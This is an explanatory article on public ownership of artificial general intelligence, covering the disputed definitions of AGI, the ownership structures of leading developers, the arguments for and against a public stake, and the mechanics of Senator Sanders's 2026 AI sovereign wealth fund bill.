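# Public ownership of artificial general intelligence: the arguments and what surveys show

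## What does it mean for AGI to be publicly owned?

Public ownership of artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that a state, or a body that holds assets on behalf of the public, owns some or all of the most capable AI systems or the companies that build them. Today private companies build those systems. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no national government running its own frontier AGI project. Proposals for public ownership range from a state fund buying some stock to the state taking over the developers. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on public ownership of AI companies.

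### What counts as AGI

AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but people who use the term disagree about nearly everything else. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in September 2026 that the field reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and has not reached it yet by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, wants a system that learns far better from far less text.

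OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a third definition of AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not apply that test when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

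This vagueness does little harm in most conversations, but it matters more when someone proposes public ownership. A law that made AGI public property as soon as it was built would need a test for whether a system was AGI, and the company that stood to lose its system would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried something close to this by contract. Under their partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, a clause whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about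 $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

A legal label can also be too broad. In an executive order on September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) pointed out that, until a new definition is ready, the word covers whatever federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. That definition would include a spam filter. Proposals that target particular companies, or shares in them, mostly avoid this problem,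 but they have to specify which companies.

### What there is to own

Nobody can own AI in the broadest sense, because it is a collection of mathematical and statistical methods. The political theorist Furendal makes this point in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) and concludes that any discussion of ownership must be about concrete things built with those methods.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, stored in a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Because files are easy to copy, the owner's control depends on secrecy and licences, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that control.

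Computing power consists of chips, buildings and electricity. It is scarce and hard to hide. Developers also rent much of what they use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A government that bought such a company would take on these commitments along with the models.

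Most training data come from people other than the AI developers who use them. Furendal's example is Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers had answered one another's questions since 2008. The company sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, it pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their posts its property.

The company is the legal entity that holds the weights, signs the contracts for computing power and employs the staff. Buying it is the simplest way to acquire all of these at once, although employees can leave, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI in 2020.

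### Control, income and access

Ownership of any of these is a bundle of separate rights. Control rights let the owner decide what happens to the asset, such as whether to train a larger model, when to release it, and whom to appoint as chief executive. Income rights entitle the owner to the profits and any gain in value. Access rights let the holder use the asset, for instance by running a model or studying its weights. Lawyers can assign each of these rights to a different party, and have done so in the AI industry.

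Microsoft's position at OpenAI shows how far the rights of ownership can be split. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (access) and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap (income). It is also a major shareholder, but it does not choose the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that only the company's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint directors, and that it can replace them at any time.

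Suppose a country sets up a fund for its citizens, and the fund receives 20% of an AI company in non-voting shares. If the company pays out $10 billion in dividends, the fund gets $2 billion, or $20 per person in a country of 100 million. If the company doubles in value, so does the fund's holding. But if the company decides to release a model that most of those citizens think is dangerous, the fund can't vote against the release, because control of the company is still entirely private.

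The income is also less secure than it looks, because the people in control decide how much of it to pay out. A fast-growing company may reinvest all its earnings in computing power, or may have no profit to share. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $16.96 billion in revenue but made an operating loss of $567 million. A fund with a claim on that quarter's operating profit would have received nothing and had to rely on the price of its shares.

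Shares can also give control without profit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five classes of stock. An independent trust holds one of them, Class T, which carries the power to elect a majority of the board but no economic rights. If a public body held a share like that, the public would have a good deal of control and none of the profit. Bostrom describes a less extreme version, in which every share earns the same profit but carries one, ten or a thousand votes depending on its class.

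### Regulation, taxation and nationalisation

A state has some of these powers over companies it does not own. It takes part of their profit through taxes and forbids certain uses of machinery through safety law. Furendal therefore doubts that productive assets are ever fully private or fully collective. Bostrom similarly observes that the US government could block an AI company's product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, without owning any shares in it.

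Public ownership would mainly add the power to set a company's direction. A regulator can forbid a release or attach conditions to it, but ordinarily it does not choose the research programme or the chief executive. As Furendal puts it, citizens facing a private AI industry can only react to its big decisions or try to limit them. An owner with enough votes can tell the company to build something else. Ownership differs less from taxation as a source of income. A tax on profits and a non-voting stake both bring in public money, but the stake also exposes the public to gains and losses in the company's value.

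Nationalisation is the most extensive form of public ownership. The state takes over a company, with or without its owners' consent, and gains both control of it and its income. A state pension fund with 1% of a developer's stock is also a public owner, but its stake is not nationalisation. State ownership does not guarantee that the public is in charge. Furendal warns that in an undemocratic state, a small political elite can exploit "collective" ownership for itself.

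The word "public" in "publicly traded company" and "public benefit corporation" does not mean public ownership. A publicly traded company is owned by private investors, and anyone can buy its shares on an exchange. A public benefit corporation is a private company whose directors must by law weigh a stated social purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this form.

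### Who owns the leading developers in late 2026

OpenAI has delayed its plans to list and is still not publicly traded. When it reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since sold a lot of new stock, so those percentages are out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. A further round in November valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

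The Foundation has power over OpenAI regardless of the size of its stake. It can halt the release of a model, notes Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the reorganisation. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI could fairly say that a charity with a duty to humanity controls it, but this differs from public ownership because voters have no part in choosing the charity's board.

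Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial share sale on record. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but a trust and the seven founders hold control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors through its Class T share, and the founders jointly cast 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a single special share, although each owns only about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A stock.

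The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Elon Musk's xAI has merged with the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 in a listing that concentrated power with Musk. Google's AI work is part of Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, and Furendal finds it the most extreme case of founder control, with Mark Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive.

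Gulf states already own a small part of the frontier AI industry through state-backed investors. Humain, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February and expected to receive SpaceX shares in exchange, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or directly to citizens. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

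### Forms of public and shared ownership

The table compares the main forms with an ordinary private company. Public AI means models, computing power or data that public bodies fund and run as a public service, alongside private ones. A purpose trust holds an asset to serve a stated purpose instead of named owners. Open global investment is Bostrom's proposal that AGI be built by companies whose shares people in many countries can buy. The table's entries describe typical designs, and the details of a real scheme could change any of them.

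| Form | Who controls | Who profits | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Founders, directors and voting shareholders | Shareholders | Customers, on the company's terms |
| Public fund with non-voting shares | The same people as before | Shareholders, including the public | Customers, on the company's terms |
| Public stake with votes | Shared between the public body and private holders | Shareholders, including the public | Customers; the public body can press for wider terms |
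| Nationalised company | The government | The state budget | Whomever the government admits |
| Public AI | A public agency | Usually nobody; the aim is a service | The general public, free or at a set price |
| Purpose trust | Trustees, within the stated purpose | The purpose | Depends on the purpose |
| Open global investment | Shareholders in many countries, some with extra votes | Shareholders, and governments through tax | Customers, within each country's rules |

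Employees can also be owners, through worker cooperatives or stock plans, which Furendal counts among the steps towards collective ownership. These arrangements spread profit and control among the staff, a much smaller group than the public.

### Four survey terms

Whether people want any of this is a question for surveys, and reading them takes a little vocabulary.

For a random sample, a pollster invites people at random, for example by drawing home addresses from a postal list, and everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, usually online and for a small reward. The pollster then weights their answers so that underrepresented groups count for more and the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.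 If people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and education, the results will still overstate the public's enthusiasm for technology.

The margin of error is how far a sample's figure is likely to fall from the true one by chance, and it doesn't include the effect of badly worded questions. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points, and halving it takes 4,000 respondents. Pollsters also report a similar figure for opt-in panels, but it is valid only if weighting has corrected for the ways the panel differs from the population.

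A split-ballot experiment measures that effect. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, asking half, for example, about "a public stake in AI companies" and the other half about "government ownership of AI companies". Because assignment is random, a gap between the groups' answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. With 500 people in each half and opinion near an even split, the gap has to exceed about 6 points. The method also works on an opt-in panel, at least for the people in it, so a poll that poorly estimates how many Americans favour a policy can still give good evidence of how much the wording changed the answers.

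## Why might AGI belong to the public?

Some arguments for public ownership of AGI are based on what the public has already put into AI, and others on what AI may do to jobs, safety and democratic government. Furendal sorts the philosophical arguments this way and asks whether a tax or a law would be enough to address each one. Often it would. For example, someone can think that the public deserves a share of the money without thinking that it should own the companies. It is also unclear which public should own AGI, since people all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from.

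### Shared knowledge

Sanders's case begins with training data. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article that preceded his bill, he argues, roughly, that AI gets its value from humanity's books, songs, computer code, research and conversations, most of which developers took without permission or payment. He reasons that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth, so the public should own part of the companies. He cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that AI models learned from the "learnings of humanity".

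Furendal thinks a licence fee could be a remedy for people who made identifiable works. In 2022, users noticed that AI image generators often imitated Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had posted many fantasy images online with detailed descriptions. Developers could pay artists like him, much as the software company Adobe has paid people for short videos of everyday actions to train a video generator. Ownership of the AI companies would not change, though the fees might make some of them unprofitable.

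Fees for data work badly for most people, because the traces one person leaves by posting, searching and clicking are worth almost nothing until someone combines them with millions of others. Furendal cites companies that help people sell their own data, where most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month. Many people also accepted terms of service long before they had heard of training data, as programmers on Stack Overflow did. Furendal therefore prefers to treat data as a "digital commons", a resource that everyone owns together and that AI companies have fenced off. Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in 1797. He held that the earth was common property, so those who turned it into private property owed something to everyone else, and he proposed a cash grant for each person at 21. If data is a commons, a person has a claim on AI's profits even if nothing they wrote is in the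 training data.

But Paine asked for money, and Furendal concedes that the commons argument shows only that the companies owe compensation, for which a universal grant or a basic income might be enough. The LPE Project, a forum for writing on law and political economy, published a stronger version, in which the compensation is co-ownership because the models would be worthless without the public's data. The models would also be worthless without chips and electricity, though, and the suppliers of those are paid without receiving half the company. Chipmakers agreed to their price in advance, while the public never agreed to one. That is a good reason to pay the public after the fact, but it doesn't establish how much to pay or why the payment should be in shares.

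*No One Can Control the Future* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, rejects the debt altogether: "Influence does not create ownership. Use does not equal debt." All new technology borrows from what came before, and a commentary in the online magazine UnHerd sees no clear line between AI and any other industry that a government might want to nationalise. Sanders could answer that AI differs in degree, since a language model is trained on a large part of everything people have published and can then compete with the people who wrote it. That is a stronger argument for paying the writers and artists who lose work than for a claim by the public at large.

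Furendal considers the objection that copying data takes nothing away from anyone. John Locke argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. AI companies put a lot of labour into cleaning data, and they pay people to correct the models. They resemble a firm that builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream, owns the electricity and leaves the water flowing for the next firm. Furendal replies that the first firms got the data when it was cheapest. Websites now charge for access, AI-written text is filling the internet, and news publishers are losing the income that paid for good writing. This reply depends on a 2024 forecast that human-written data would run short and that models trained on other models' output would get worse. If developers can make good training data in other ways, later firms have lost less than Furendal supposes.

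Supporters of a public fund often compare AI with oil. Norway and Alaska put oil revenue into public funds, and Enrique Dans, a Spanish technology columnist, extends the idea to AI in El Español's *La gran privatización de lo común* (2026). Dans writes that the oil was underground before any company or shareholder existed, and that AI's raw material is in us. Dans accepts that investors bought the chips and took the risks, but argues that some of the profit comes from the common resource and not from the risk. Dans wants the public to receive a reasonable share of that part and does not want to nationalise anything.

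The comparison with oil has two weaknesses. Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue, as the Hoover Institution points out, whereas Sanders would transfer shares from private companies. Oilfields also lie within a country's borders, while training data comes from around the world. Sanders credits the knowledge in AI to "humanity" but would pay only "the American people". The economist Cecilia Rikap calls this a nationalist trap in *Yapay zekâ insanlığın bir ürünüdür*, the Turkish translation of an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, and wants a fund that belongs to the people of the world.

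The size of each payment depends on whether the money goes to Americans or to everyone on Earth. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. Splitting the same $350 billion among all 8.2 billion people would give each about $43.

### Publicly funded science

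Taxpayers also have a claim to a share in the AI companies, because public money paid for much of the science behind AI and people who fund a successful venture normally share in the proceeds. In *Bernie's AI Fix*, Francis (2026) cites a $4.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to Stanford University in the mid-1990s. The grant supported a digital library project by Larry Page and Sergey Brin that became Google. Francis adds that US defence and space agencies subsidised the development of integrated circuits, the internet and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. According to Furendal, academic institutions developed most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s.

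However, these were grants, not investments. Governments generally pay for basic research so that anyone can use it, and they expect to get their money back through new products and the taxes on them. Reason magazine compares Sanders's argument with President Obama's 2012 remark to business owners, "you didn't build that", and argues that providing the infrastructure around a company doesn't give a state a right to its profits.

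Private investors have also paid for most of the expensive model training. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent about $900 training its first Transformer, the 2017 design that current language models are based on, and about $190 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023. That year, companies released 108 major models and academic institutions released 28.

The argument is better suited to money the state has not yet handed over. A government can ask for shares as a condition of a grant, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn the grant down. The Trump administration took roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for federal grants, though the magazine Reason objects that Washington had already promised the money. A tax on profits is a more natural way to collect a return on research grants made decades ago without such terms.

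Of the arguments for public ownership, the one from public funding best supports national ownership, because the US agencies spent American taxes. But Rikap notes that the models draw on a worldwide network of scientists, many of them in public institutions, so other governments could also claim a share.

### Taking shares or buying them

Sanders's tax would give the state shares without paying for them. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* calls that confiscation and cites the clause of the US Constitution that requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. IANS (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges.

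Whether the state can fairly take shares in AI companies without paying for them depends on why it wants them. If the companies owe the public for its data or its research money, handing over shares could settle the debt, provided the debt is as large as the value of the shares. Nobody has shown that it amounts to half of each company. If the state wants the shares because public control would be good for democracy, or because citizens will need the income, the investors have done nothing to lose their right to a fair price, just as a landowner is paid when the government needs land for a road. Some shareholders also bought in recently and had no part in collecting the data, including the ordinary investors who bought stock in SpaceX, xAI's owner, when it went public.

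Buying the leading companies would be very expensive. Francis thinks buying half of them would be impossible at their current valuations. The expense may be one reason the arguments about debt are so prominent.

### Democratic authority

Sanders also objects to who makes the decisions, and wrote that the fate of humanity must not be settled "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". His objection rests on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. AI companies make such decisions, and outsiders have no direct say. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that help decide who gets a loan or a university place and what political content people see. The economist Max Kasy sees the central question as what AI systems should optimise for. At present, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy decides this.

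Furendal argues that even if company executives wanted what the public wants, nobody would have authorised them to decide and nobody could hold them to account. Furendal draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a business.

Voters have indirect control, since they elect the legislators who regulate companies. Carmakers and drug companies also make decisions that affect millions of outsiders, and most democracies handle this through safety law while leaving the companies in private hands. A defender of private ownership can add that customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state. This argument is less convincing for AI than for cars, because someone whose bank uses a model to refuse loans did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

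The public could also gain a stronger say over AI without owning shares. *The Right to AI* calls for citizens to deliberate on how developers use data, what goals they give their algorithms and how people can seek redress. Kasy wants the people AI affects to have a say in setting its objectives. A legislature could provide for both, for instance by giving a citizens' panel the power to reject certain uses.

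The case for a democratic say supports public ownership only if owners control what they own, and Furendal has doubts about that. Shareholders own a large listed company together, but its executives arguably control it. A public fund could have the same problem. Voters would choose politicians, who would appoint the fund's managers, who would elect directors, who would supervise the executives. Furendal suggests state-run AI enterprises with a mandate from voters, or board seats for civil society groups and citizens' funds, and admits that none of these is perfect. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) criticizes the left for mostly ignoring who would make the decisions. It points out that President Trump has also argued for a large government stake.

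Rikap expects Elon Musk, for example, to keep control of SpaceX even if Sanders succeeds. Musk owns 42% of the company but has 80% to 85% of the votes, because his shares carry ten times the voting power of ordinary ones. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* weakens this objection because it would give the public fund half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. Musk's share of the votes would fall by half, to between 40% and 43%. The fund would have enough votes to block a proposal, but not enough to pass one alone.

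Rikap's other example is harder to answer. AI developers depend on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so these three companies can steer businesses they don't own. If a government bought only OpenAI, the company would still depend on those cloud services.

Some critics accept public ownership in principle but worry about its effects. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that government stakes would politicise the industry, deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. Furendal replies that a public project on the scale of the Apollo programme or CERN, the European physics laboratory, could compete for talented staff, since many engineers care about more than pay. He adds that voters should decide how fast AI advances, and that they might want rapid progress or might think it wasteful for several companies to build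 nearly identical models. Only the first reply addresses whether public ownership would slow AI down, and it remains a prediction because no public body has yet built a leading AI model.

If everyone affected by AI should have a say in it, an American fund would include too few people. Furendal writes that nationalising Silicon Valley's biggest companies might empower Americans but would still leave most of the world's people without influence. Rikap wants public institutions that are independent of both companies and individual governments, but no such institution has authority over AI companies.

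### Concentrated power

Furendal finds the argument from power the most compelling case for public ownership. Wealthy owners can gain political influence by lobbying, and also because politicians avoid decisions that might drive investment abroad. AI could make a few companies so rich that governments could no longer tax or regulate them effectively. Remedies that rely on taxes or regulation would then fail, and the public would have to change who owns the companies. Sending everyone a cheque would not help, because the companies would keep their power.

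This is the only one of Furendal's arguments that a well-designed tax clearly cannot satisfy. But a government too weak to tax an AI company is also too weak to take half of it, so the state would have to act early, before anyone can be sure that the company's power will last. Reason gives Facebook as an example of a mistaken forecast. Many people in the 2010s considered it too dominant to leave alone, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, and in November 2025 a federal court ruled that regulators had failed to prove that its parent company, Meta, held a monopoly. Reason argues that the government might have made Facebook's dominance permanent by turning it into a regulated utility. The example is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Meta also owns Instagram and a company can stay powerful after its first product goes out of fashion.

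Competition law is another option, which Furendal's comparison leaves out. Breaking up a company disperses its power, while nationalising it moves that power to the state. Liberals who want to keep political and economic power apart will prefer the break-up. So does Dean Baker, a left-wing economist who admires Sanders. In *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published in The National Memo, he asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over private businesses. Part-ownership could also make the state a more lenient regulator. One objection, made in an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, is that it would entangle the public interest with the companies' profits and valuations.

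### If wages shrink

The economic argument for public ownership is that it would give the public some of the income that automation shifts from workers to the owners of capital. If AI does much of the work that people now do, less of a country's income will go to wages. Most welfare states rely heavily on taxing wages, so they would lose revenue just as more people needed help. *¿De quién es la inteligencia artificial?* (Dans, 2026) cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood on the need to rethink tax systems designed for economies in which human labour mattered more.

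AI executives' own warnings support the argument. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's fear that displaced workers could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict this can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That is a fair point against those executives, but it doesn't show that nationalisation is the best response.

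Baker doubts the first premise. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour of work should be rising quickly, but he found that US productivity growth was extremely weak in the two quarters before he wrote. Many economists are more worried, and *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) links the laureates' warning to Sanders's fund. The argument can still hold despite this disagreement if the fund works as insurance, since it would be worth little if AI disappointed and a great deal if AI companies came to earn much of the world's income.

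A tax could achieve most of what public ownership would. In an economy with an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital, a government that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15% raises 18 + 6 = 24. If automation cuts wages to 40 and lifts capital income to 60, the same rates raise only 12 + 9 = 21. Raising the rate on capital to 20% brings the total back to 24 without any transfer of shares. The main difficulty is that capital can move to countries with lower taxes, and a government that already holds shares is less exposed to that.

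Baker favours having every company, not just those working on AI, pay its corporate tax in non-voting shares, so that a 25% tax rate would mean handing over a 25% stake. He would also lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours a week to 32, so that workers could take some of the gains as free time. The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, thinks the US government doesn't need a fund. Congress can vote to pay every American $1,000 a month, and in his view such spending is limited by inflation, not by the balance of an investment account.

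Furendal agrees that higher taxes on capital might be enough, though he expects little from voluntary pledges by companies to give away part of a future windfall. He sees a political advantage in ownership, because people tend to resent a tax as the loss of something that is theirs, whereas a dividend goes to someone who already owns part of the company. Nolan makes a similar point about Social Security, the US state pension, which politicians find hard to cut because workers feel that they have paid for it. Alaska's experience only partly supports this idea. The state's fund has paid residents a dividend for decades, but according to the findings in Sanders's bill, the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

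Owning capital also differs from owning AI companies. If competition makes AI cheap, much of the gain will go to the businesses that use it and to their customers. A fund with shares across the whole stock market would capture more of that gain than one that held only AI developers. Neither fund would need voting rights, because the argument is about income.

Wages may also be lost in one country while the profits go to another. When a call centre in Manila closes because a Californian company's model can do the work, an American fund does nothing for the call centre's workers. The Philippine government could buy shares in listed AI companies through a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, but it would need the money before the jobs disappeared.

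### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good, such as a stable climate, if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this argument to AI safety. A company pays for its own safety work, but most of the benefit goes to other people.

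Suppose a test would cost a developer $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which $50 million would fall on the developer. A developer that cares only about profit would skip the test because running it would lose the developer $50 million, even though the world as a whole would gain $900 million.

The usual remedies are to require the test by law or to pay for it with public money. A government can do either without owning the developer, just as it can build lighthouses without buying the ships. Blomquist and colleagues use the idea to support international coordination and public investment, but they decline to recommend particular policies.

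Access to AGI is what economists call a club good, like a satellite network, rather than a public good, because a developer can cut off anyone who doesn't pay. Knowledge about safety is much closer to a public good, because once one laboratory publishes a way to test models, every other laboratory can use it. But research into how models work internally can help developers build more powerful models as well as make models easier to supervise, so competing governments have a reason to keep it secret.

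A public owner that put its citizens' safety ahead of its dividends would count harm to them that a private company ignores. If a fifth of the harm in the example fell on the owner's country, the test would save that country $200 million and be worth its cost. If only a twentieth did, the government would have the same reason to skip the test as the private developer. National ownership would therefore reduce the undersupply without ending it, since states can also leave other countries to bear the harm.

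How much public ownership could help depends on the kind of safety work. Blomquist and colleagues note that a single breakthrough, such as a reliable way to prove how a system will behave, could benefit everyone. A rich state could fund that research alone, through grants or a laboratory it owned, and publish the result. But if one careless developer anywhere can endanger everyone, safety depends on the developer with the weakest standards, and public ownership of the American companies would not change developers elsewhere.

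That problem calls for rules in every country, but Blomquist and colleagues foresee two difficulties. Describing safety as everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states building the most advanced systems. Poorer countries may also fear that safety requirements will hold back their development. These countries raised the same concern about limits on emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

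## How would a public stake in AI companies work?

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on June 18, 2026, would put half the shares of every large American AI company into a public fund. That summer, OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed a much smaller stake, which the company would give up voluntarily. Only Sanders's plan would give the public much control.

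### A tax paid in new shares

Sanders describes the transfer as a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock instead of cash. Under the US Senate's text of the bill, each company would create new shares and issue them to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. An investor with ten of the original shares would keep all ten, but would own 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company would get no money for the new shares, so in principle its total value would stay the same and each share would be worth half as much.

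The rule applies to each class of shares separately, which would have odd results at companies with unusual control arrangements. Anthropic, for example, would have to create a second Class T share for the Treasury, and the trust that holds the existing one would presumably have to agree with the government on the four directors the class elects. Anthropic could not use its charter to refuse, because the bill overrides any charter limit on issuing shares.

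The tax is "one-time" only for the shares that exist when a company first pays it. Afterwards, the company would owe the fund one new share for every share it issued to anyone else, including employees. A company that underpaid would owe shares as if the rate were 60%.

### Which companies would have to pay

Sanders's bill avoids having to define AGI by covering any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware for them, advanced robotics, or "AI services". It defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved. Large customers would have to report their purchases to help the tax authority find these companies. The US Senate summary of the bill puts the reporting threshold at $25 million.

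These categories reach well beyond the companies that make chatbots. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026; the headline should say "a year", not "a month") lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Sanders's argument that AI companies took the public's writing without paying for it doesn't fit Dell well, because Dell sells servers. He would need a different argument for taking half of its AI business, such as that the public will need income if wages shrink.

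Companies that do both AI and other work would have 90 days to separate the two, and the tax would fall only on the AI part. After that, the AI business could not lend to or own shares in a non-AI company, or form a joint venture or share directors with one. Microsoft would probably have to sell its OpenAI shares or move them into its separated AI business.

Axios doubts that anyone could draw the line, and compares the task to telling online from offline business in 1998. Google, for instance, runs its Gemini models inside its search engine, so search advertising income could arguably fall on either side. The deadline is also very short. AT&T, the US telephone monopoly, had almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

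### Who would vote the shares

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and the members representing labour, AI expertise and public safety, and the Speaker of the House those for the vice-chair and the experts in fund management and privacy. The minority leaders would supply no lists, but no party could have more than four seats.

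Members would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not take a job at one for five years after leaving.

The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. Sanders said the commission could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

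The commission would have to use the same shares to earn income and to restrain the companies, so blocking a lucrative product would reduce what it could pay the public. Reason goes further, arguing that companies run against their own financial interests can hardly stay profitable and that the fund would then fail. That is too strong, since solvency is one of the five goals and plenty of companies survive on modest profits.

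Share buybacks could turn the fund's half of the votes into a majority. If the fund owned 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company bought back ten from private investors, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6%. Private shareholders who wanted to prevent a government majority would have a strong reason to oppose buybacks.

The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use them to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the fund's directors have the same goals. The ban might also hinder those goals. If the commission decided that every developer should delay a dangerous kind of model, voting for the delay at each company could count as coordination.

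### What each American would receive

The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year, minus its running costs. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates a payment of more than $1,000 per person, assuming the fund is worth $7 trillion. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million US residents.

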